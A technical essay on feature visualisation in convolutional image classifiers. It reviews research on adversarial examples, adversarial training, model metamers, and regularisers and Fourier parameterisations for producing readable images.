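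An image can be the exact solution to an optimisation problem and still tell a viewer very little, so noise does not necessarily mean that the search has failed. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives an example using a linear classifier that told threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate. In a linear model, the signs of the weights give the most damaging change exactly, without a search. Adding this change with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate to 99%. Displayed as an image, the change does not look related to threes or sevens.

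### Checkerboards in the gradient

Summing explains how a faint pattern can have a large effect, but not why the patterns in unconstrained images are so often regular grids. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the grids to the way convolutional networks shrink an image.

Many layers apply their filter only at every second position, and the distance between positions is called the stride. In a row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 has windows covering pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 lie in two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 lie in only one. In the backward pass, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from every window that contains it. If all the contributions are equal, pixel 3 gets twice the gradient of pixel 4.

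In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply. Away from the border of the image, the number of windows that contain each pixel forms the pattern

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Some pixels thus get four times the gradient of others, regardless of the picture's content. Gradient ascent adds this pattern to the image at every step, and several strided layers can produce grids at several scales. Training could in principle find weights that even out the contributions. Odena and colleagues observed that it rarely does so completely in networks that generate images, where the same overlap occurs in the forward pass.

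Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, so in the backward pass only that value's position gets any gradient. Odena and colleagues believed that this causes the irregular high-frequency patterns that appear alongside the grids.

Two experiments tested the explanation. In one, a generator learned to make images by following the gradient of a second network, which judged whether an image was real. When the first layer of the second network had a stride of 2, the generated images showed a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the pattern was very mild. In the other experiment, DeepDream pictures had severe artefacts when the network always saw the image in the same position, and fewer when the software shifted the image at every step.

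The checkerboard reflects a real property of the network, whose output depends more on some pixels than on their neighbours. The network did not learn this uneven dependence from photographs of peppers or birds. Odena and colleagues suggested that it might also make adversarial examples worse, but they did not investigate this. The checkerboard cannot be the only cause of unreadable images, because the linear classifier for threes and sevens also produced them and had no strides or pooling.

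### Inputs that training never covered

Training fits the weights to labelled photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all the images that 150,528 numbers can describe. The training images include no static, so nothing in training lowers the "bell pepper" score for static.

Under Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis, a classifier that learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given an image, divides the entire space of images among the classes. The region assigned to "starfish" can be far larger than the part of it that photographs of starfish occupy. An image far from the region's borders gets high confidence even if it resembles no photograph. They suggested that a generative model, which also estimates how probable the image itself is, might discount the confidence for improbable images. At the time, no such model could handle images as large as ImageNet's.

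Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for small images, random noise can produce confident misclassifications without any search. They fed 10,000 images of noise to a deep digit classifier, which assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear classifier did so for 59.8%. A type of network whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point gave no confident classifications, but such networks generalise poorly to new photographs.

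"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that evolving fooling images over thousands of generations was unnecessary, except perhaps for ImageNet, and that the images' rich structure came from the encoding. The encoding does explain the symmetry and repetition, since the direct encoding produced static instead. It explains less well why the baseball images had red stitching. The encoding can produce many regular patterns, and the classifier's scores determined which survived.

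Adding fooling images to the training set didn't stop the digit classifier from being fooled by new ones. Nguyen and colleagues gave the classifier an eleventh class for fooling images, filled it with 6,000 of them and trained a new network. An evolutionary algorithm then found new images that this network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The researchers repeated the cycle 15 times without success, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set.

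The same treatment worked better for ImageNet. After they added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network had largely learned to recognise the style of the indirect encoding. It put 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures in the class for fooling images, although people had bred them to look like recognisable things. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, but a single gradient step applied to the noise misled it again.

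Generative training alone did not solve the problem either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model that misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of adversarial ones. Their adversarial digits were only slightly altered, so the test doesn't show whether a model of image probabilities could at least flag static, as Nguyen and colleagues had proposed.

### Artefacts or features

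The noise in an image optimised without constraints may be an artefact of searching among inputs unlike any photograph, in which case it makes sense to suppress it and look at what remains. *Feature Visualization* leans towards this view and describes the patterns as a kind of cheating, which activates neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. But the noise may also contain patterns that the network uses to classify photographs, and a cleaner image would then leave out part of what the network detects.

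Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for real patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

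It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, and an invisible change to the image can shift it by 5.9, as in the linear unit above. The feature helps classify unaltered photographs, but an adversary can reverse its sign. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that improves accuracy, whether it detects ears or is non-robust like this one.

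"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment to find out whether non-robust features exist in real data. The researchers built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They took an image, say of a dog, chose a new class, say "cat", and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary trained network classified the image as a cat. They stored it with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

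They did this in two versions. In one, they picked the new class at random for each image, so the visible content of an image did not predict its label. In the other, they gave every image from the same original class the same new label. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of dogs will classify real dogs as cats. It can do well on the test only if it learns from the invisible changes. The accuracies on unaltered test images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet were as follows.

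| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so even in the harder version the new network learned something true about real cats and dogs from the invisible changes. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-label set. The original network's adversarial examples most often misled the architectures that learned most from that set, as one would expect if networks are vulnerable to each other's examples because they pick up the same features.

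"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that the priors that make feature visualisations readable hide predictive features that the network depends on. It concludes that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from other researchers. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an adversarial change might add faint traces of ordinary, robust features to the relabelled images. He found that these traces could account for a small part of the test accuracy in the random-label version. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed-label version controls for this, since the robust features there point to the wrong class. That seems right,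 and it makes the 43.7% and 64.4% stronger evidence than the higher figures.

A second objection, which Goh (2019) raised in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, is that the definition counts a function as useful and non-robust even if it merely adds a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one. The sum correlates with the label, and an adversary can flip it through the fragile part, but that part contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this. They replied that their experiments show such sums cannot be the full explanation, because a network trained on useless fragile features would have failed on real images.

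Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network can't learn to classify by training on them. Some adversarial examples are therefore ordinary bugs. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their results do not rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

People may be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and chose which label a computer would give each one. For most of the images, they picked the right label at rates well above chance. Choosing from a short list is much easier than naming an image unprompted, but the results suggest that some of what looks like noise is hard for people to see rather than invisible to them.

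*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another possible cause of adversarial examples. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. A small change aimed at one feature would then disturb others that use the same neurons. On this account, the features are real, but the interference between them is a side effect of how the network stores them.

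The relabelling experiment establishes less about feature visualisation than the paper's title might suggest, because it made small changes to real photographs and targeted class outputs. An image that begins as noise and maximises a unit in a middle layer may contain predictive patterns of this kind, but it may also contain checkerboards, and nobody can tell by looking which parts are predictive. Such an image also lies far outside the network's training data. The digit classifier that gave confident answers to pure random noise was not detecting a useful feature of any digit, because the noise contained none.

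Still, the result shows that some of the noise is not an artefact. Regularisers and priors act only on the image, so they can remove a non-robust pattern from it but not from the network. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that training has to discourage the network from using such patterns.

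## What changes when the network resists small perturbations

Researchers can test where the noise comes from by training the network to ignore faint patterns, without constraining the search any further. The images should become cleaner if the noise depends on what the network responds to, and stay noisy if the search alone produces it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is for an image $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that a small change $\delta$ can produce:

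$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right].$$

For each training image, an inner search looks for the change of length at most $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer despite this change. The inner search follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, as feature visualisation does.

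Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used $\varepsilon = 3$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, with seven inner steps per image. A change of length 3, spread evenly over an image 224 pixels square, moves each value by about 0.0077, or two of the 255 brightness steps.

Suppose that cats and dogs differ in two patterns. A visible pattern measures +10 in photographs of cats and −10 in photographs of dogs, and a faint one measures +1 and −1, in the same units as $\varepsilon$. Either pattern is enough to classify unaltered photographs perfectly, so ordinary training can reinforce both. But a change of length 3 can reduce the faint pattern in a photograph of a cat from +1 to −2, and the visible pattern only from +10 to +7. A network that relies on the faint pattern therefore misclassifies the altered cats, and adversarial training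 shifts its weights towards the visible pattern.

### Free searches in robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues compared robust and ordinary versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier with 50 layers. They trained robust versions on ImageNet and on a reduced set that groups some of its classes into nine, such as "dog" and "insect". They then maximised the activation of single units in the layer just before the logits, starting from noise or a random photograph and taking 200 steps with no regulariser. Their limit of 1,000 on the length of the total change had no effect, because two images of this size are never more than 388 apart.

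In the ordinary network, the search easily found images that strongly activated a unit, but they tended to resemble the starting image or to contain patterns that were hard to make out. In the robust network, the search produced recognisable features, and a given unit yielded the same feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that feature. When the researchers stopped the search as soon as the chosen unit exceeded all the others in its layer, the feature appeared in the starting photograph without erasing its contents. For example, one unit added stripes and another added red limbs.

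The researchers also tried the usual regularisation on an ordinary network, shifting and rotating the image during the search. They chose VGG16, an older classifier, because it gave the best-looking results. The images improved but were still harder to recognise than those the robust network produced without regularisation. The researchers made all these comparisons by eye and didn't test whether other people could name the features.

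Inversion gave the same contrast. In an ordinary network, researchers could make one photograph's activations match those of another while hardly changing the picture. In the robust network, a close match required a change much larger than the length of 3 used in training, and the result looked like the second photograph. Training against small changes had therefore also altered how the network responded to much larger ones. The same happened with photographs from classes that the network had never been trained on.

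In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures of whole classes. They used the same architecture, again with $\varepsilon = 3$ for ImageNet, and raised the target class's score for 60 steps while keeping the image within a distance of 40 from its starting point. They described the results as diverse and realistic, and evaluated them with two measures. The Inception Score is high when a second classifier confidently assigns each picture to a class and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

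| ImageNet pictures | Inception Score | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 331.9 | not given |
| BigGAN, a leading generator at the time | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |

The robust classifier beat BigGAN on the Inception Score but did much worse on the other measure. Santurkar and colleagues explained that the classifier's pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so tend to produce the confident predictions that raise the Inception Score. The score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures look real.

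Santurkar and colleagues drew their starting images from a normal distribution fitted to real photographs of the target class, so typical colours and a rough layout were present before the search began. The images that Engstrom and colleagues generated from plain noise are therefore better evidence that the recognisable content comes from the network.

Robustness doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the right features. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras despite small perturbations, limiting how much each pixel could change rather than the perturbation's total length. The classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and changing zebra images along its gradient didn't turn them into plausible horses. A sky is large and visible, so a small perturbation can't remove it.

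### Why the gradients look meaningful

When following a classifier's gradient makes an image look more like the target class to a person, researchers say that the classifier has perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether adversarial training was necessary for this. They tried randomised smoothing, which replaces a network $f$ with its average output over many noisy copies of the image:

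$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \left[ f(x + \eta) \right].$$

They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures with $\sigma = 0.5$ and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images again resembled the target classes but often weren't coherent as a whole. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With less noise the search scattered parts of the object around the image, and with more it tended to produce a single object.

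So aligned gradients can arise without adversarial training. But the experiment changes the search as well as the network, because averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image also regularises the image. It therefore separates their effects less cleanly than the comparison by Engstrom and colleagues. Kaur and colleagues did not establish what causes the alignment.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed one. Real photographs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. At any photograph, the gradient splits into a part along the surface, which leads towards other plausible photographs, and a part that points off it. The fraction

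$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f - \nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

measures how much of the gradient points off the surface, where $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$ is the part along it.

Suppose that images have two pixels and that in every real photograph both are equally bright. The manifold is then the line $x_1 = x_2$. For a unit with weights $(3, 4)$, only 2% of the squared gradient points off the line, so a search brightens both pixels by similar amounts, and the result resembles a brighter photograph. For a unit with weights $(3, -4)$, 98% does. This second unit measures brightness on real photographs, since $3x_1 - 4x_2 = -x_1$ when the pixels are equal, but a search brightens one pixel and darkens the other, producing an image unlike any photograph.

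Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, $\rho$ is also the share of the network's response that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. A network's gradients therefore lie close to the manifold exactly when the network is much less sensitive to changes that lead off the manifold than to changes along it.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but it reduces sensitivity to changes off the image manifold more than to changes along it. The proposed explanation is that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose the rest without misclassifying any photograph. Ordinary training doesn't penalise sensitivity. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or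 accuracy.

To test the explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at increasing strength. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

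The gradients looked most meaningful at intermediate strength, in the sense that they were most similar to the direction in which a separately trained diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more probable. The researchers measured that similarity with AlexNet's activations rather than with human judges. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof that robust training must produce this pattern.

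The link between robustness and perceptually aligned gradients may run in both directions. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022) describes a way to train networks to have aligned gradients without using adversarial examples, and according to Srinivas and colleagues, this made the networks more robust.

### A different network, at a cost

Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues reported the following accuracies for ResNet-50. The attacks are adversarial changes of length up to 3.

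| Data and training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| Nine groups, ordinary | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Nine groups, robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |

The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate pictures was only 45% accurate. *MAGIC* (2022) instead generated images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which was trained against weaker perturbations and kept a high accuracy.

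A more serious objection for feature visualisation is that the images describe the robust network, not the ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues say their images contain no added bias because the search uses no prior. This is true of the search, but they also describe robustness as a prior on the features a network can learn. The choice of permitted changes $\delta$ determines which patterns the network must ignore, and they recommend choosing changes that people also ignore, so some of the resemblance to human vision is built in. Someone studying an ordinary classifier already in use can't replace it with a robust one and assume that the two detect the same things.

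The benefit may also be limited to some kinds of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that in image classification, features learned by adversarial training are often easier for people to interpret. It also reports that in some other kinds of data, robust features don't match patterns people can perceive, and adversarial training can make a network's behaviour harder to explain.

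Recent image generators use robust classifiers mainly as components. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses one to guide an image towards a chosen class. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, say that adversarial training lacks generative ability, which suggests that standards have risen since 2019. Yin et al., in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, add a training objective that teaches the classifier which images are probable, and report ImageNet results that match or surpass those of several dedicated generators. For feature visualisation, this brings back the problem of separating what a classifier detects from what a model of images adds.

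### Model metamers

A recognisable image shows that a unit responds to something people can see, but it doesn't show what else would produce the same response. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) looked for such alternatives by generating model metamers, which are stimuli that produce nearly the same activations in a layer as a natural image or sound. The method starts from noise and adjusts it until the activations match, without a regulariser. Activations in every later layer then match too, so the network assigns the metamer to the same class as the original.

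About 20 people per experiment sorted the images into 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For ten ordinary networks, people's accuracy fell from layer to layer and was near chance for the last layers. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Metamers from late layers of networks that recognise spoken words sounded like noise.

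Adversarial training made the visual metamers more recognisable in all five robust networks first tested, though those from late layers were still not fully recognisable. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. This needn't conflict with the results of Kaur and colleagues, whose noise was far stronger. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 194 over a full image, compared with the limit of 3 in the adversarial training described above.

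More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that were easier to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust versions of AlexNet. One blurred its signals slightly before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. Metamers from the version with blurring were much easier to recognise, so recognisability depends on how a network reduces resolution as well as on how robust it is.

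Other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by matching one image to several networks, switching between them every few steps. Metamers from the late layers of a single network stayed unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks could look natural. Much of what makes a metamer look like noise therefore seems specific to one network.

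### Features or search

Feather and colleagues also changed the search and the network separately. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet easier to recognise, but adversarially training the network helped more, even without the penalty. Together with the images that Engstrom and colleagues generated from noise, this is good evidence that a search without a penalty produces noisy images only if the network is sensitive to noisy patterns.

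It is unclear whether those patterns help an ordinary network to classify photographs, because adversarial training suppresses fragile patterns whether or not they are useful. The drop in ImageNet accuracy fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that some of them are useful, but Engstrom and colleagues note that classifying ImageNet robustly is also a harder learning problem. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues removed much of the off-manifold sensitivity and the networks were still accurate, which suggests that much of it was unnecessary. The patterns are probably a mixture of useful features and sensitivity that ordinary training never removed, but nobody has measured the proportions. For a trained network that must stay unchanged, researchers can only constrain the search.

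## Hand-designed regularisers and image parameterisations

The usual way to constrain the search is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big].$$

The regulariser $R$ assigns each image a number, which is large for the kind of image the researcher wants to avoid. When its weight $\lambda$ is zero, the search is unconstrained. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result gives little information about the unit, because it is close to whatever image minimises $R$, often a uniform grey.

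Gradient ascent needs only one change, which is to follow $\partial a/\partial x - \lambda\, \partial R/\partial x$ at every step. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, used a more general form. After each step of size $\eta$ they applied an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right).$$

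Some useful operations, such as setting the faintest pixels to zero, do not correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

### Penalties on pixel values

Simonyan and colleagues used the squared norm $R(x) = \|x\|_2^2$, whose gradient is $2x$. Each step therefore shrinks every pixel by the same fraction, which Yosinski and colleagues implemented as $r(x) = (1 - \theta)x$. This shrinking prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but it also weakens real highlights and deep shadows. When they made it too strong, the search failed.

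An image's norm doesn't depend on how its pixels are arranged, so shuffling a photograph into static leaves the norm unchanged. A norm penalty can therefore limit the contrast of noise, but it doesn't favour a recognisable picture over noise of equal contrast.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a steeper penalty. They divided the length of each pixel's red-green-blue vector by a typical length and raised the result to the power $\alpha = 6$. A pixel at twice the typical intensity then receives $2^6 = 64$ times the penalty of a typical one, compared with 4 times under the squared norm, so ordinary pixels are barely penalised. They also set a hard limit at twice the typical intensity, but with this limit alone, many pixels ended up at the maximum. The steeper penalty discourages intense colours whether or not the unit responds to them.

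Even with these limits, almost every pixel has some gradient, so faint patterns spread over the whole image. Yosinski and colleagues tried two ways of clearing them. One sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. The other does this to the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimated as

$$\Big|\sum_{c} x_c \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_c}\Big|,$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours. An exact measurement would need a separate forward pass for every pixel. Clipping leaves the main object on an empty background, so it can also erase surroundings that really do raise the activation a little. When they clipped too many pixels, the images became harder to interpret.

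### Total variation and blurring

To penalise noise specifically, a regulariser has to compare neighbouring pixels. Total variation adds up their differences. In the version that Mahendran and Vedaldi used, leaving out constants,

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps of size 1, so its penalty is 3. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same norm but only one jump, so its penalty is 1. The penalty removes patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, but fur, grass and fine stripes also alternate, so it penalises them as much as noise of the same contrast.

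The exponent $\beta$ affects how sharp the edges are. With $\beta = 1$, the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 and the gradual edge 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 both have a penalty of 1. With $\beta = 2$, the gradual edge's penalty falls to $3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, so the search tends to soften outlines. However, $\beta = 1$ produced isolated spikes when Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a layer of AlexNet. In two dimensions, a sharp change around a tiny area adds little to the penalty because its boundary is short. Values of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but blurred the picture. An exponent below 1 matches the statistics of real photographs better, but according to Mahendran and Vedaldi it makes the spikes worse. They used 2 for most experiments.

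Blurring has almost the same effect as the $\beta = 2$ penalty. To see what it removes, it helps to describe an image by its frequencies. A pattern has a high frequency if it repeats many times across the image, and a low one if it changes slowly. A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every $p$ pixels by

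$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. For $\sigma = 1$, a wave that repeats every 2 pixels keeps 0.7% of its strength, and one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 93%. After ten blurs the coarser wave is down to 46% as well, unless the gradient keeps rebuilding it. Yosinski and colleagues blurred only every fourth step, partly to save computing time. The setting they liked best combined a blur of width 1 with a very weak norm penalty.

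Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that blurring the image after every step is equivalent to penalising the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Both methods remove real edges along with noise. A bilateral filter preserves strong edges better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value. *Feature Visualization* describes the bilateral filter as only a slight improvement.

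No smoothing method was best for every network. Baust and colleagues reconstructed 1,000 photographs, one per ImageNet class, from a late layer of one classifier and used a second classifier to label the results. For reconstructions from VGG19, the label was right 44.0% of the time with total variation and 13.8% with a method that smooths both the gradient and the image. For DenseNet121, a newer and deeper network, the figures were 5.9% with total variation and 10.4% with the double smoothing.

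### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

A different approach leaves the image's content alone and asks that it keep working after small changes. If $\tau$ is a random transformation, such as a shift by a few pixels, the objective becomes

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \big[\, a(\tau(x)) \,\big].$$

The software doesn't compute this average. It draws a new transformation at each step and follows the gradient for the transformed image.

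Randomly shifting the image during the search suppresses patterns that work only at one exact position, including those that depend on the uneven gradients of strided layers. For example, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights in one-pixel-wide stripes that alternate between +1 and −1. An image with the same stripes activates it strongly, but shifting the image by one pixel puts every stripe on a weight of the opposite sign and makes the activation strongly negative. Over many random shifts these effects cancel, so adding such stripes does not increase the average activation. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift leaves 75% of the activation.

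Mahendran and Vedaldi tested shifts on AlexNet's "tree frog" output and got larger, crisper structures. This is an advantage over blurring, which suppresses fine detail even when it would survive a shift. For inversion, they turned the shifts off after 300 steps and ran 50 more, which slightly reduced the mismatch.

Random transformations can make a unit look less selective than it is. For example, a unit that responds only to lines within a degree or two of vertical loses activation when the software rotates the image by up to 5 degrees, so the search may produce thicker or more varied lines to compensate. Random scaling can similarly hide a preference for one exact size.

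### Changing the variables

The remaining technique is to change a set of numbers $u$ from which the software computes the image, rather than changing the pixels directly. Researchers call these numbers the parameterisation of the image.

*Feature Visualization* uses frequencies. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ splits an image into waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and the inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up again. The image is

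$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(S u),$$

where $S$ multiplies each frequency by its own fixed scale. Now let $g$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to the strength of one frequency in the image, and $s$ that frequency's scale. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to $u$ is $s g$, so a step of size $\epsilon$ changes $u$ by $\epsilon s g$. The image contains $s u$, not $u$, and therefore changes by

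$$s \times \epsilon s g = \epsilon s^2 g.$$

In photographs, the typical magnitude of a frequency component falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, so setting the scale to $s = 1/f$ gives all the variables a similar typical magnitude. Under plain gradient ascent, the scale affects each update twice, once in the variable's gradient and once when the variable is multiplied by $s$ to give the component. A component with ten times the frequency therefore changes a hundred times less for the same gradient with respect to the component. Adam roughly evens out the variables' step sizes, so the scale applies only once and the higher-frequency component changes about ten times less.

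For the same objective, the direction of steepest ascent depends on which variables the software uses to describe the image. Suppose a unit has weights $(3, -4)$ on a two-pixel image and the search starts at $(0, 0)$. A step of size 0.1 in the pixel values gives $(0.3, -0.4)$, which makes one pixel brighter and the other darker. If the variables are instead the pixels' shared brightness and their difference, with the difference scaled by 0.1, the same step size gives about $(-0.05, -0.05)$, which makes both pixels slightly darker. The first step raises the activation by 2.5 and the second by only 0.07.

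The method, known in optimisation as preconditioning, may also correct a bias in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues measured the average activations of the edge filters in a network's first layer. The average was 90 for the five lowest-frequency filters and 5.4 for the five highest-frequency filters, presumably because photographs contain much more low-frequency content. To use both, the second layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. These larger weights would multiply the gradient in the backward pass and fill the image with fine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues offered this as a tentative explanation and did not test it further.

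Earlier methods blurred the gradient before adding it to the image. This blurs each added pattern only once, whereas blurring the image weakens the pattern again at every step. Baust and colleagues proposed a gentler filter for the gradient, which divides a wave of angular frequency $\omega$ by $1 + \gamma\omega^2$, where the constant $\gamma$ sets the strength. At high frequencies the filter's response falls off as $1/\omega^2$, the same rate as the $s^2$ of the Fourier parameterisation, while a Gaussian's falls off far more steeply. In their images of a king crab, the gentler filter gave sharper detail than the Gaussian.

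### Colours and the full recipe

Colours need separate treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training photographs. The Cholesky decomposition factors the colours' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as $L L^\top$. The software optimises three uncorrelated numbers $v$ for each pixel and computes the colours as $L v$. As with the frequencies, $L$ enters twice, so a gradient $g$ in the colours moves them by $\epsilon\,\Sigma g$.

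Suppose there were only two colours, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. A gradient of $(1, 1)$, which brightens both, moves each by $1.9\epsilon$. A gradient of $(1, -1)$, which brightens one and darkens the other, moves each by only $0.1\epsilon$. Brightness therefore changes 19 times faster than hue. This limits the garish colours of unconstrained images, but optimisation also takes many more steps to produce pure red for a unit that responds to it.

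Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from one recipe. The optimiser is Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, and it takes 2,560 steps on the colour-decorrelated Fourier variables. At each step the software transforms the image as follows before measuring the activation:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
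4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The recipe has no explicit penalty $R$. *Feature Visualization* reports that the new variables made the images look much better and develop faster, and that adding the transformations improved them further. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also warn that a fair comparison is difficult because each method has its own settings to tune.

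### Faster search or hidden regulariser

Optimising an image's frequencies instead of its pixels doesn't rule out any image. Every image can be described either way and produces the same activation, so the objective has the same peaks. If a unit has only one peak, a long enough search would end at the same image in either parameterisation, but if it has many, the change of variables can lead the search to a different one.

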